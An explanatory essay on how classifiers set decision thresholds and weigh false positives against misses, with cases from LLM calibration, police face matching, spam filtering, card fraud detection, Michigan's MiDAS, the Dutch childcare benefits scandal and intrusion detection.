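Language models tend to be overconfident when asked how confident they are. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, asks for a confidence figure with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3% of the answers right, and its calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 89 percentage points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got about 25% right and had a calibration error of 50 points. The test exaggerates the problem because its developers discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer. But *Large Language Models are Overconfident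 and Amplify Human Bias* (Sun et al., 2025) also found overconfidence on reasoning problems. The five models studied overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

Newer models have since replaced these and may be better calibrated, but an update can also make calibration worse. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later stages that made the model more useful as an assistant. Organizations therefore have to check the calibration of each version on their own cases.

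Even a well-calibrated score may depend on which model produced it. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 models in the same way on different random samples from COMPAS, a dataset used in research on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. All 100 models agreed about one person in the test data but split evenly on another, so whether the second person was classified as a likely reoffender would depend on which model a court used.

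They measured how common this was using self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a case. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. With random forests, a standard type of classifier, about half the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly. For almost a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so their classifications were effectively arbitrary. Overall error rates don't reveal this, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

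Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and making no decision when the models disagree too much. This removes some arbitrary decisions, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because models trained on the same mislabeled data can all make the same mistake.

### Changed conditions and adversaries

Calibration is based on past data, so it may not hold when the data changes. Belani warned that new words keep entering Wikipedia, so a detector needs frequent retraining, and that nobody knew how quickly vandalism itself was changing. The organization may notice such a change late, because the detector still produces scores between 0 and 1, some of them above 0.99.

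Adversaries deliberately change the messages or other inputs that a system classifies. A spammer can open an account with a mail service, send drafts to it and reword them until one reaches the inbox. The filter may still give the old spam a score of 0.999, but the spammer now sends only the low-scoring version. A higher threshold for blocking mail makes this easier, since the spammer has to lower the score by less. A lower threshold catches more of the reworded messages until the spammer rewords them again, but it also blocks more honest mail.

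### Errors outside the score

A correct classification can still lead to the wrong action. A face matcher may correctly match two photographs of the same woman when one of them is filed under someone else's name. A camera may correctly recognize a man on a watchlist after a court has withdrawn the warrant for his arrest. Raising the threshold wouldn't help in either case, because the error is in the record.

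In November 2026, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, by Wilding and Milmo, reported that the photographs police search include those of many people who were never charged with a crime. A correct match with a photograph the police should have deleted can therefore make someone a suspect. Outdated information can do much greater harm in war, as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, appears to show.

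### Amazon's 80% and 99%

Police face matching has most of these problems. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, at Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80%. The software matched 28 members to other people's arrest photographs, and people of color were overrepresented among the 28.

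Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was suitable for recognizing everyday objects or for social media, but not for police work. It recommended 95% for the police, and soon afterwards 99%. It then ran its own test, comparing the members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces at 99%, and found no false matches.

Both tests can be right, because they used different thresholds. But customers chose their own threshold, and the default was 80%. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police user of Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo that it set no threshold. Its investigators looked at the five most similar faces, however weak the resemblance.

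The percentages were also easy to misread because they measured how similar two faces were, not how likely the two faces were to belong to the same person. All 28 matches were wrong, although each had a similarity of at least 80%. If the person searched for isn't in the database, every match is wrong, even one that scores 99%.

### The UK's national database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and do so around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An investigator submits a picture, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the photographs that resemble it most. A trained operator and an investigating officer are then supposed to check the results and look for other evidence.

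The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, made by Cognitec, with pictures of 401 volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. The table's second column gives the share of the first group of searches that found the right person. The other columns give the share of the second group that returned at least one wrong person.

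| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another 7% of the people in the collection. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than 1% more but makes wrong matches 12 times as common.

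The same threshold also produces different error rates for different groups. At 0.80, one search in 10 for a Black woman who wasn't in the collection returned a wrong match, compared with one in 1,000 for a White woman. The figure for Black women is imprecise because only 60 took part, but even a cautious estimate is around 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the wrong matches for everyone, but the software was then unequal in how often it found the volunteers, identifying 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones.

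A wrong match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. How many people are harmed depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. At a threshold of 0.70, 34% of NPL's searches for people outside the database returned a wrong match when each group was equally represented. When NPL reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, the figure fell to 13%, because most arrests are of White men, whom the software seldom mismatched. Black women accounted for 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the people wrongly ranked first.

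The system probably makes more errors in everyday use than NPL's figures suggest. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, while a security camera may catch a blurred face from above. NPL notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of the images. The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection. If wrong matches increased in proportion, as they did with the live watchlists, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. This estimate is rough because the two collections contain different mixes of people and some software adjusts for the size of the database.

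### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

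The documents describe this as a serious loss of effectiveness, but the figures include all potential matches, whether or not they were correct. In NPL's test, the system still found 92% of the people it should have found at the strictest threshold. A much larger fall in real use means that police pictures are worse than the volunteers' pictures, that many of the lost matches were wrong, or both. Judging the decision would require knowing how many correct matches were lost at the higher threshold, which the published figures don't show.

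Some evidence suggests that useful matches are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 Police Scotland searches of the national database (1.5%).

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person is in the collection. In NPL's overall results, this rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large.

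The best argument for a low threshold is that a match is only a lead. If two trained people look at every match and then seek other evidence, a wrong match wastes some of their time, whereas a missed one may leave a rapist unidentified. Wilding and Boffey add that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

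The argument fails if officers treat matches as more than leads, because a threshold low enough to generate leads is too low to identify someone. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found some officers had relied too heavily on matches without enough other checks, and that forces didn't always record their searches. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

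People outside the police had little chance to object. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had not known about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. In March 2026 a Home Office minister told Parliament that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). The government has since announced plans for an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

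A better algorithm may ease the trade-off. NPL also tested Idemia's software, which the Home Office has chosen for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the software found every person it should have and made no wrong matches, in any group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Cognitec's software uses a different scale, so a rule such as "act only above 0.8" would be meaningless for Idemia's. As of March 2026, the police had not yet tested Idemia's software in operational use.

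### What a fixed threshold is good for

A fixed threshold is still useful, mainly because it is simple to audit. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a set of UK government records, lists the threshold, watchlist size, number of faces scanned and number of wrong alerts for each deployment, so anyone can check whether the operators kept to the rule. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, a camera set to a threshold of 0.64 scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. If operators could choose a new threshold each day, they would be tempted to lower it whenever they wanted more matches, and after a wrongful stop it would be hard to tell whether the software or the setting was to blame.

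A system with a fixed threshold can also perform well. In 2024–25, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a threshold of 0.6, and 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The force had evidence for that threshold from NPL's 2023 test of the same kind of software. ID Tech Wire reported that the test found no significant difference between groups at 0.60, but an imbalance at 0.58 and below.

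That evidence supports a floor for one action, one model version and one population. A floor forbids action below a certain score, and the organization can still require further checks above it. The floor needs a new test whenever the action, model version or population changes. A software update alone can make a new test necessary. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5, from 2020, when Cognitec had already reached version 5.9.

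Another option is to cap the false positive rate, as Neyman and Pearson's method does, instead of fixing the score. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this when it compares face-matching algorithms. It sets each algorithm's threshold to limit the false positive rate to 0.3%, then measures how many people the algorithm misses. This works for any scale of scores, and a police force could use it to reset the threshold after each update. An auditor would then need a record of the settings and test images that resemble the ones the police submit. The force would also have to decide whether to apply the limit to everyone together or to each group separately. In NPL's test, a threshold of 0.85 met a limit of 0.3% overall, but the rate for Black women was four times that.

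## How much error do spam filters and fraud engines tolerate?

A spam filter can move a suspected message to a junk folder, return it to the sender or delete it. The acceptable error rate depends on which it does. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) measured the difference on 1,099 messages, 481 of them spam. The sample left out most mail from regular correspondents, which an address book would let through anyway, so it was harder to sort than a normal inbox.

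They gave a blocked legitimate message three weights. If the filter deleted blocked messages, losing one legitimate message counted as much as missing 999 spam messages. If the filter returned the message and asked the sender to post it again to a private address, the weight was 9, which allowed for the sender's extra work. A recipient who didn't care about the sender's trouble could use a weight of 1. Under the cost formula, these weights give thresholds of 0.999, 0.9 and 0.5.

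The table shows the best results at each weight. The last two columns give the cost of having no filter divided by the cost of having one, so a filter is worth using only if this ratio is above 1. The keyword rules came with Microsoft Outlook 2000.

| Weight | Spam caught | Precision | Benefit of the trained filter | Benefit of the keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96.8% | 4.95 | 2.01 |
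| 9 | 76% | 98.5% | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 999 | 47% | 98.8% | 0.15 | 0.04 |

At a weight of 999, having no filter was better, even though almost 99% of the blocked messages were spam. The reported rates imply that the filter blocked about 226 spam messages and 3 legitimate ones. Those three counted as 2,997 missed spam messages, far more than the 481 the recipient would have had to delete by hand without a filter. With the same errors, the filter would have been worth using at any weight below about 75. At 999, even a filter that caught all the spam but blocked one legitimate message would have been twice as bad as none.

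Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that filters needed a safety net for blocked mail. The junk folder provides one, so filters can have error rates that would be unacceptable if they deleted mail. In 2002 SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, caught 87% of spam in its developers' tests and wrongly marked 0.4% of legitimate messages as spam. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would find one in the junk folder about every five days.

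The same year, developers of the Python programming language were testing their own spam filter. One of them noticed that its wrong scores were far off, so having a person check the doubtful cases wouldn't catch its mistakes. Peters (2002), in *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, replied that even if a score of 0.9995 is accurate, one message in 2,000 with that score isn't spam, and that only a filter that never flags anything has no false positives. Peters called the choice of the largest acceptable false positive rate "far more a social than a technical issue".

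Large mail providers now report much lower rates. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure measures recall and doesn't count the legitimate mail that Gmail blocks by mistake. Google's best-known figure for that error dates from 2015, when it said that less than 0.05% of legitimate mail landed in the spam folder. At a rate of 0.05%, a person who gets 50 legitimate messages a day would lose one to the spam folder about every 40 days.

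### Training a filter to lose less mail

Developers usually train a filter to be accurate across all messages, then raise the threshold until it blocks few legitimate ones. In *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (2006), Yih, Goodman and Hulten tried training a filter specifically for that strict threshold. They trained a first model on all the messages and discarded those it scored as unlikely to be spam. This removed legitimate mail that was easy to recognize, along with spam so well disguised that a strict filter would miss it anyway. They then trained a second model on the rest to separate ordinary spam from legitimate mail that resembles it. Words like "unsubscribe" and "click" counted for less in the second model, probably because legitimate newsletters use them too.

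They also tried a simpler method, counting each legitimate message ten times during training. Elkan had argued that this kind of reweighting would make little difference to naive Bayes, the type of model Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. Yih and colleagues found that it reduced missed spam by about 10% at the same false positive rate. Combining the two methods reduced missed spam by up to 40% for naive Bayes and about 20% for logistic regression.

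The test used 150,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled, about 3% of them incorrectly. When the filter's measured false positive rate was 3% or less, most of its apparent mistakes were therefore the users' mistakes, which shows how hard low error rates are to measure. The filter's real false positives were usually legitimate advertisements and rarely personal mail. A lost advertisement and a lost job offer count equally toward the false positive rate, so the rate can overstate or understate the harm a filter does.

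### A threshold for every payment

Fraud is much rarer among card payments than spam is among emails. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), about 0.015% of card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 were fraudulent, or one in 6,700. By value, the share was 0.033%. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts the figure for payments of all kinds at roughly one in 10,000.

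As with the mail detector, the base rate is so low that even a good fraud engine mostly flags honest customers. If an engine with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens a million card payments, 150 of them fraudulent, its precision is only 11%. That is too weak to justify closing an account, but a bank could reasonably text the customer.

As in Elkan's card example, the threshold for flagging a payment should fall as the amount rises. *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) uses simpler costs, in which the bank loses the amount of any fraudulent payment it approves, while an extra security check can cost the same for every payment.

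Many banks can approve a payment, decline it, or ask the customer for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Suppose declining an honest payment costs a bank $20 in annoyance and lost business. Asking for a code costs 50 cents on average, because some honest customers give up, and stops nine in ten fraudulent payments. The cheapest action then depends on the probability of fraud.

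| | $20 payment | $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | below 2.8% | below 0.03% |
| Ask for a code | 2.8% to 89% | 0.03% to 8.9% |
| Decline | above 89% | above 8.9% |
| Decline, if the bank can't ask for a code | above 50% | above 1% |

Suppose two payments each have a 2% chance of being fraudulent. For a $20 payment, approving it costs 40 cents on average, asking the customer for a code costs 54 cents, and refusing it costs $19.60, so the bank should approve it. For a $2,000 payment, approving it costs $40, asking for a code costs $4.50, and refusing it still costs $19.60, so the bank should ask for a code. If it couldn't, it would have to refuse the payment, even though the customer is 98% likely to be honest.

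In *From Prediction to Decision* (2026), Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues at U.S. Bank used 24.4 million simulated card transactions to test fraud thresholds that vary with the payment amount. About 0.11% of the transactions in the test data were fraudulent. Their assumed costs imply that a bank should block the largest payments when the chance of fraud reaches about 5%, and payments with a tenth as much at stake when it reaches about 23%. For every 1,000 payments, blocking nothing lost about $6, while a model with these thresholds gained $123. Retraining the model to maximize the money saved raised the gain to $135, compared with the $184 a perfect detector would have gained.

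Three standard methods for training a model on data with few fraud cases did worse than blocking no payments. They gave fraud cases more weight, repeated them, or concentrated on cases that were hard to classify. All three made the model overestimate how common fraud was, and the third led it to block 31% of all payments. As with the Wikipedia vandalism detector, a threshold derived from costs did harm when the scores were wrong.

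Some research still uses one cost ratio for every payment. *SecureBank* (2025) treats a missed fraud as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which it labels an assumption rather than an estimate for banks in general. In its validation data, the best threshold produced 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a total cost of 684. The missed frauds account for 650 of that total, and would whether they were for $20 or $2,000 each.

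### When banks may skip the extra check

EU law requires the extra check by default for electronic payments. The regulation published on EUR-Lex requires at least two of three kinds of proof, which are something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A bank may skip the check for a remote payment it judges low-risk, but only if its fraud rate for that type of payment is low enough. Larger payments require a lower rate.

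| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate for remote card payments | Highest fraud rate for remote bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A bank that wants to skip the check for card payments of up to €100 needs a fraud rate of 0.13% or less, as the EBA has confirmed. The bank must also look for warning signs in real time, including unusual spending, unfamiliar devices and malware.

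These limits are a rare case of a regulator stating a tolerable error rate in numbers. But they cap the fraud that gets through, so they don't measure how good the fraud engine is. A bank whose customers seldom attract criminals can meet them with a weak engine. A bank could also meet them by refusing many honest payments, because the limits don't cover false positives.

It is hard to say how much fraud the extra check prevents. According to the EBA, card payments within the European Economic Area that skipped the check in 2024 had twice the fraud rate of those that went through it. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher among those that customers had authenticated. The EBA attributes this to banks asking for proof mostly on large or risky transfers, while the exempt ones include transfers between a customer's own accounts. A fair test would compare similar payments with and without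 the check.

Transfer fraud doesn't always involve a stolen password or card. In 2024, more than half its value came from criminals who tricked customers into sending the money themselves. A deceived customer will enter the verification code, so the check can confirm who is paying but not that the payment is safe.

Banks and customers may also prefer different thresholds. In 2024, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers, compared with 38% for cards. A bank that expects to bear 15% of a $2,000 loss has $300 at stake. In the example above, if the bank could only approve or decline, it would decline payments with more than about a 6% chance of fraud. Counting the customer's loss as well would lower that threshold to 1%. A European bank that uses an exemption to skip the extra check becomes liable for unauthorized payments, which gives it a reason to count more of the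 loss.

### Honest payments that banks refuse

A false decline occurs when a bank refuses an honest payment because it suspects fraud. The customer may have another card, or may be unable to pay for a hotel room late at night. European regulators publish detailed figures on successful fraud, but no equally thorough figures exist for false declines. A bank often can't tell that it made one unless the customer complains.

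In an October 2025 survey of 5,000 consumers by the research firm Javelin, 20% said they had had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous 12 months. Of those, 70% thought such declines were necessary to prevent wider problems, according to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*. Some of the declined payments must have been fraudulent, so the share of people with a false decline is below 20%. The survey suggests that many people tolerate declines when they can see the purpose and put things right quickly.

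Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) estimates that false declines cost the card industry $213 billion worldwide in 2025. The consultancy sells research on how to reduce them, so the figure deserves caution. When a wrongly declined customer pays with another bank's card instead, the first bank loses a fee but the second earns one, so adding up individual banks' losses can greatly overstate the combined loss.

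### Review queues

When analysts can examine only a limited number of suspicious payments a day, the bank must also decide which ones they see first. Ranking payments by fraud score puts those most likely to be fraudulent at the top, while ranking them by the score multiplied by the amount prioritizes those with the most money at risk.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) compared ranking payments by fraud score with ranking them by score times amount. It used real online card payments, 3.4% of which were fraudulent in the test period. With enough analysts to review 1% of payments, ranking by score found 19% of the money lost to fraud, while ranking by score times amount found 38%. But the share of flagged money that was fraudulent fell from 89% to 33%, so analysts spent more of their time on large honest payments.

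A compromise ranking, which multiplied the score by the square root of the amount, found 34% of the money and put fewer honest payments near the top. On a simulated dataset where fraud was easier to detect, all the rankings found about 99% of the money, so the choice of ranking mattered little. The better ranking therefore depends on the detector as well as on what the bank wants to protect. Ranking by money alone may also keep customers with small balances waiting, even though losing $50 can hurt them more than losing $2,000 hurts someone else.

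### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Governments use similar software to look for fraud in unemployment insurance, childcare allowances and welfare. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records and opened a case when they disagreed. MiDAS based its automatic findings on mismatches and questionnaire answers. Because it did not use an estimated probability of fraud, the agency had no threshold to raise.

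Some mismatches arose because employers reported wages by quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, MiDAS would treat her as earning $500 a week while she was unemployed, even though she and her employer had both told the truth.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If they chose certain answers or didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case, even if they had never seen the questions.

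Accused claimants had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest at 12% a year. Someone accused over $2,000 in benefits could owe $10,000 before interest. The agency garnished wages and seized tax refunds, and some of the accused filed for bankruptcy. It demanded nearly $20,000 from one man, Grant Bauserman, and took his tax refund before withdrawing the accusation.

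The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and about 85% were wrong. Staff were involved in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Altogether, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings and said it would refund about $21 million.

The 85% figure means that the precision of MiDAS's automatic findings was about 15%, although news reports often call it the system's error rate. The review examined only people the agency had accused, so it measured neither the false positive rate nor recall, and nobody knows how much real fraud MiDAS missed.

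Claimants challenged the system in several lawsuits. In 2017 the state settled a federal case by agreeing to review past fraud findings and not to resume making them by computer alone. In 2019 a federal appeals court let other claimants continue suing agency officials for taking their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a real chance to respond. Bauserman had sued the agency in state court in 2015. The state argued first that the claim was too late and then that the court couldn't award damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument in July 2022, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million, after some of the accused had waited more than seven years.

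### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare allowance by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but this didn't prevent serious harm. The model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials didn't learn why the model had selected a case.

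Parents under investigation could lose the allowance while they searched for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. Under the strict interpretation of the law at the time, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or couldn't prove having paid it, might have to repay the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused many of these parents a normal repayment plan because it believed they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

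The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes or jobs, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, but was still processing claims years later.

It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Many of the worst cases began when officials investigated childcare agencies and treated every parent who used them as a suspect. The strict repayment rules would also have ruined families that officials had picked by hand. A more accurate model would have sent fewer honest parents into the process, but those it did send would still have faced huge debts over small mistakes.

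### Newer benefit checks

Amsterdam tried to do better with a system called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and recommended some for investigation. The city left out nationality and gender, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and tested for bias before using the system. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an examination of the project in June 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data.

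The city then tried the system on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and Amsterdam abandoned it. The trial probably did little harm, because a flag led to a caseworker's investigation rather than an automatic refusal and the city had decided in advance to compare the system with its existing practice.

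In 2025, the UK's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country and not returned. The records were incomplete, and many of the parents had gone on holiday and come home. During a trial, the authority had also looked for signs that a parent was still working in the UK, but it dropped that step when it expanded the program. Payroll records could have cleared many of these parents before they lost any money. The authority later apologized and restored the step.

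### Similar flags, very different harm

About 15% of MiDAS's automatic findings were right, slightly better than the 11% precision of the card fraud engine in the example above. The card engine is useful because most of the people it flags only have to enter a code. MiDAS used similarly weak evidence to declare people guilty of fraud. The systems also differed in who had to prove what and in how easily someone could correct a mistake.

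| System | What a flag leads to | What the affected person must do | How a mistake gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The message goes to a junk folder | Check the folder | The recipient moves the message back |
| Card fraud engine | A request for a code, or a refusal | Confirm their identity | The customer enters the code, calls the bank or uses another card |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud, with penalties | Answer within ten days, then appeal | A review or lawsuit, often years later |
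| Dutch childcare model | An investigation, sometimes with the allowance stopped | Produce full records | Government compensation, years later |

A bank customer can easily prove they have the right phone by entering a code, but a Michigan claimant had to prove they hadn't intended to deceive, sometimes about paperwork from several years earlier. Honest people fail the second kind of test far more often. A system that treats failure as guilt will count many of them as successful detections, so MiDAS's records would have looked excellent to anyone who counted fraud findings without checking them.

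Delay makes a mistaken benefit decision much more harmful than a mistaken card refusal. A family that loses its allowance in March may miss the rent in April and face eviction by summer, and a refund three years later won't undo that. The threshold formula should therefore count all the harm a false positive is likely to cause before someone corrects it. An agency can reduce that harm by continuing to pay while it investigates. If it overpays someone for two months, it can usually recover at least part of the money.

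The Michigan agency could have used the same mismatches safely. A clerk could have called the employer of the woman who seemed to earn $500 a week while unemployed and asked which weeks she had worked. At 15% precision, about one call in seven would have revealed fraud, and the other six would have taken a few minutes each.

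## How should threat classifiers trade missed dangers against false alarms?

A school that suspects a student has a gun can't take a week to check, as an agency that suspects benefit fraud can. If the classifier misses a real threat, people may die, so the cost formula gives a low threshold. But real threats are very rare, so at a low threshold almost every alarm will be false.

Suppose one case in a million is a real threat, and a classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million cases, it will raise about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1,010 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true if acting means opening a suitcase at an airport, but it may not be if acting means sending armed police. If an armed response to a false alarm killed someone once in 1,000 times, false alarms would kill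 about one person for every threat the system caught.

Better recall hardly changes this. Perfect recall would add one true alarm per 100 million cases and leave the 100,000 false ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be true.

### Intrusion alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through the same problem for software that watches a computer network for intruders. He imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect 10 records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. A single security officer, who also has other duties, handles the alarms.

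The table applies Axelsson's assumptions to three false positive rates. Its daily alarm counts use his grouping of the records into 100,000 events of 10 records each.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Axelsson concluded that the detector needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. He based this more on trust than on workload, since even an officer with time to examine 100 alarms a day would soon stop taking them seriously if 98% were false. He knew of no experiments on security officers, so he relied on research in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

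He then compared this requirement with published test results. Detectors that flag any unusual behavior had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best detectors that look for signs of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, but they caught far fewer new kinds of attack.

The required false alarm rate depends on what counts as a case. One false alarm a day is 1 in 100,000 events but 1 in a million records, so a vendor can make a detector look ten times better by counting records. False alarms per day and precision are harder to manipulate this way. Axelsson also acknowledged that someone using a stolen account might leave traces in far more than 10 records, which would give the detector more chances to catch them.

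Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, raised the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 10 times that of a false alarm. Among attacks of familiar types, they then caught 82% of those in which an ordinary user seizes full control of a machine, up from 62%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 1.8%. This trade looks favorable in their test data, where about 80% of the connections were attacks. On Axelsson's network, the same change would add 200 false alarms a day to the 1,600 the officer already had, and would catch only slightly more of the two attacks.

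### Alarm fatigue

The rarity of attacks remains a main cause of alert fatigue more than two decades after Axelsson's paper, according to the research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes this fatigue as a mixture of many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure, which makes analysts less attentive and less consistent. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using language models to sort alerts, gives the example of the data breach at the retailer Target, where security software had raised alerts but they were lost among the others.

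The survey's measures of fatigue include the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision. If one of those alerts is a real attack, the organization has missed it even though the detector flagged it. A more sensitive detector can therefore reduce the number of attacks a team stops. Suppose a team can investigate 100 alerts a day. At a low threshold, the detector raises 1,000 alerts that include all 10 of the day's attacks, but a team that picks alerts at random will investigate only one of the 10 on average. At a higher threshold, the detector raises 100 alerts that include 7 attacks, and the team investigates all 7. Ranking alerts by score would help at the low threshold if real attacks usually score higher than false alarms.

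### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Many systems reduce false alarms by using two checks. A cheap, sensitive check examines every case, and a slower, more precise check examines only the cases the first one flags. Suppose 100 of 100 million cases are real threats. The cheap check costs a hundredth of a cent per case, has a recall of 99% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. The slower check costs one cent per case, has a recall of 98% and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases.

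| | Threats flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | $10,000 |
| Careful check alone | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% | $1,000,000 |
| Cheap check, then careful check | 97 | 1,000 | 9% | $20,000 |

Running a cheap check on everything and a careful check only on what the cheap one flags costs a fiftieth as much as running the careful check on everything. It also raises a hundredth as many false alarms, but it misses one more threat. The cheap check needs a low threshold for flagging because any threat it misses never reaches the careful check.

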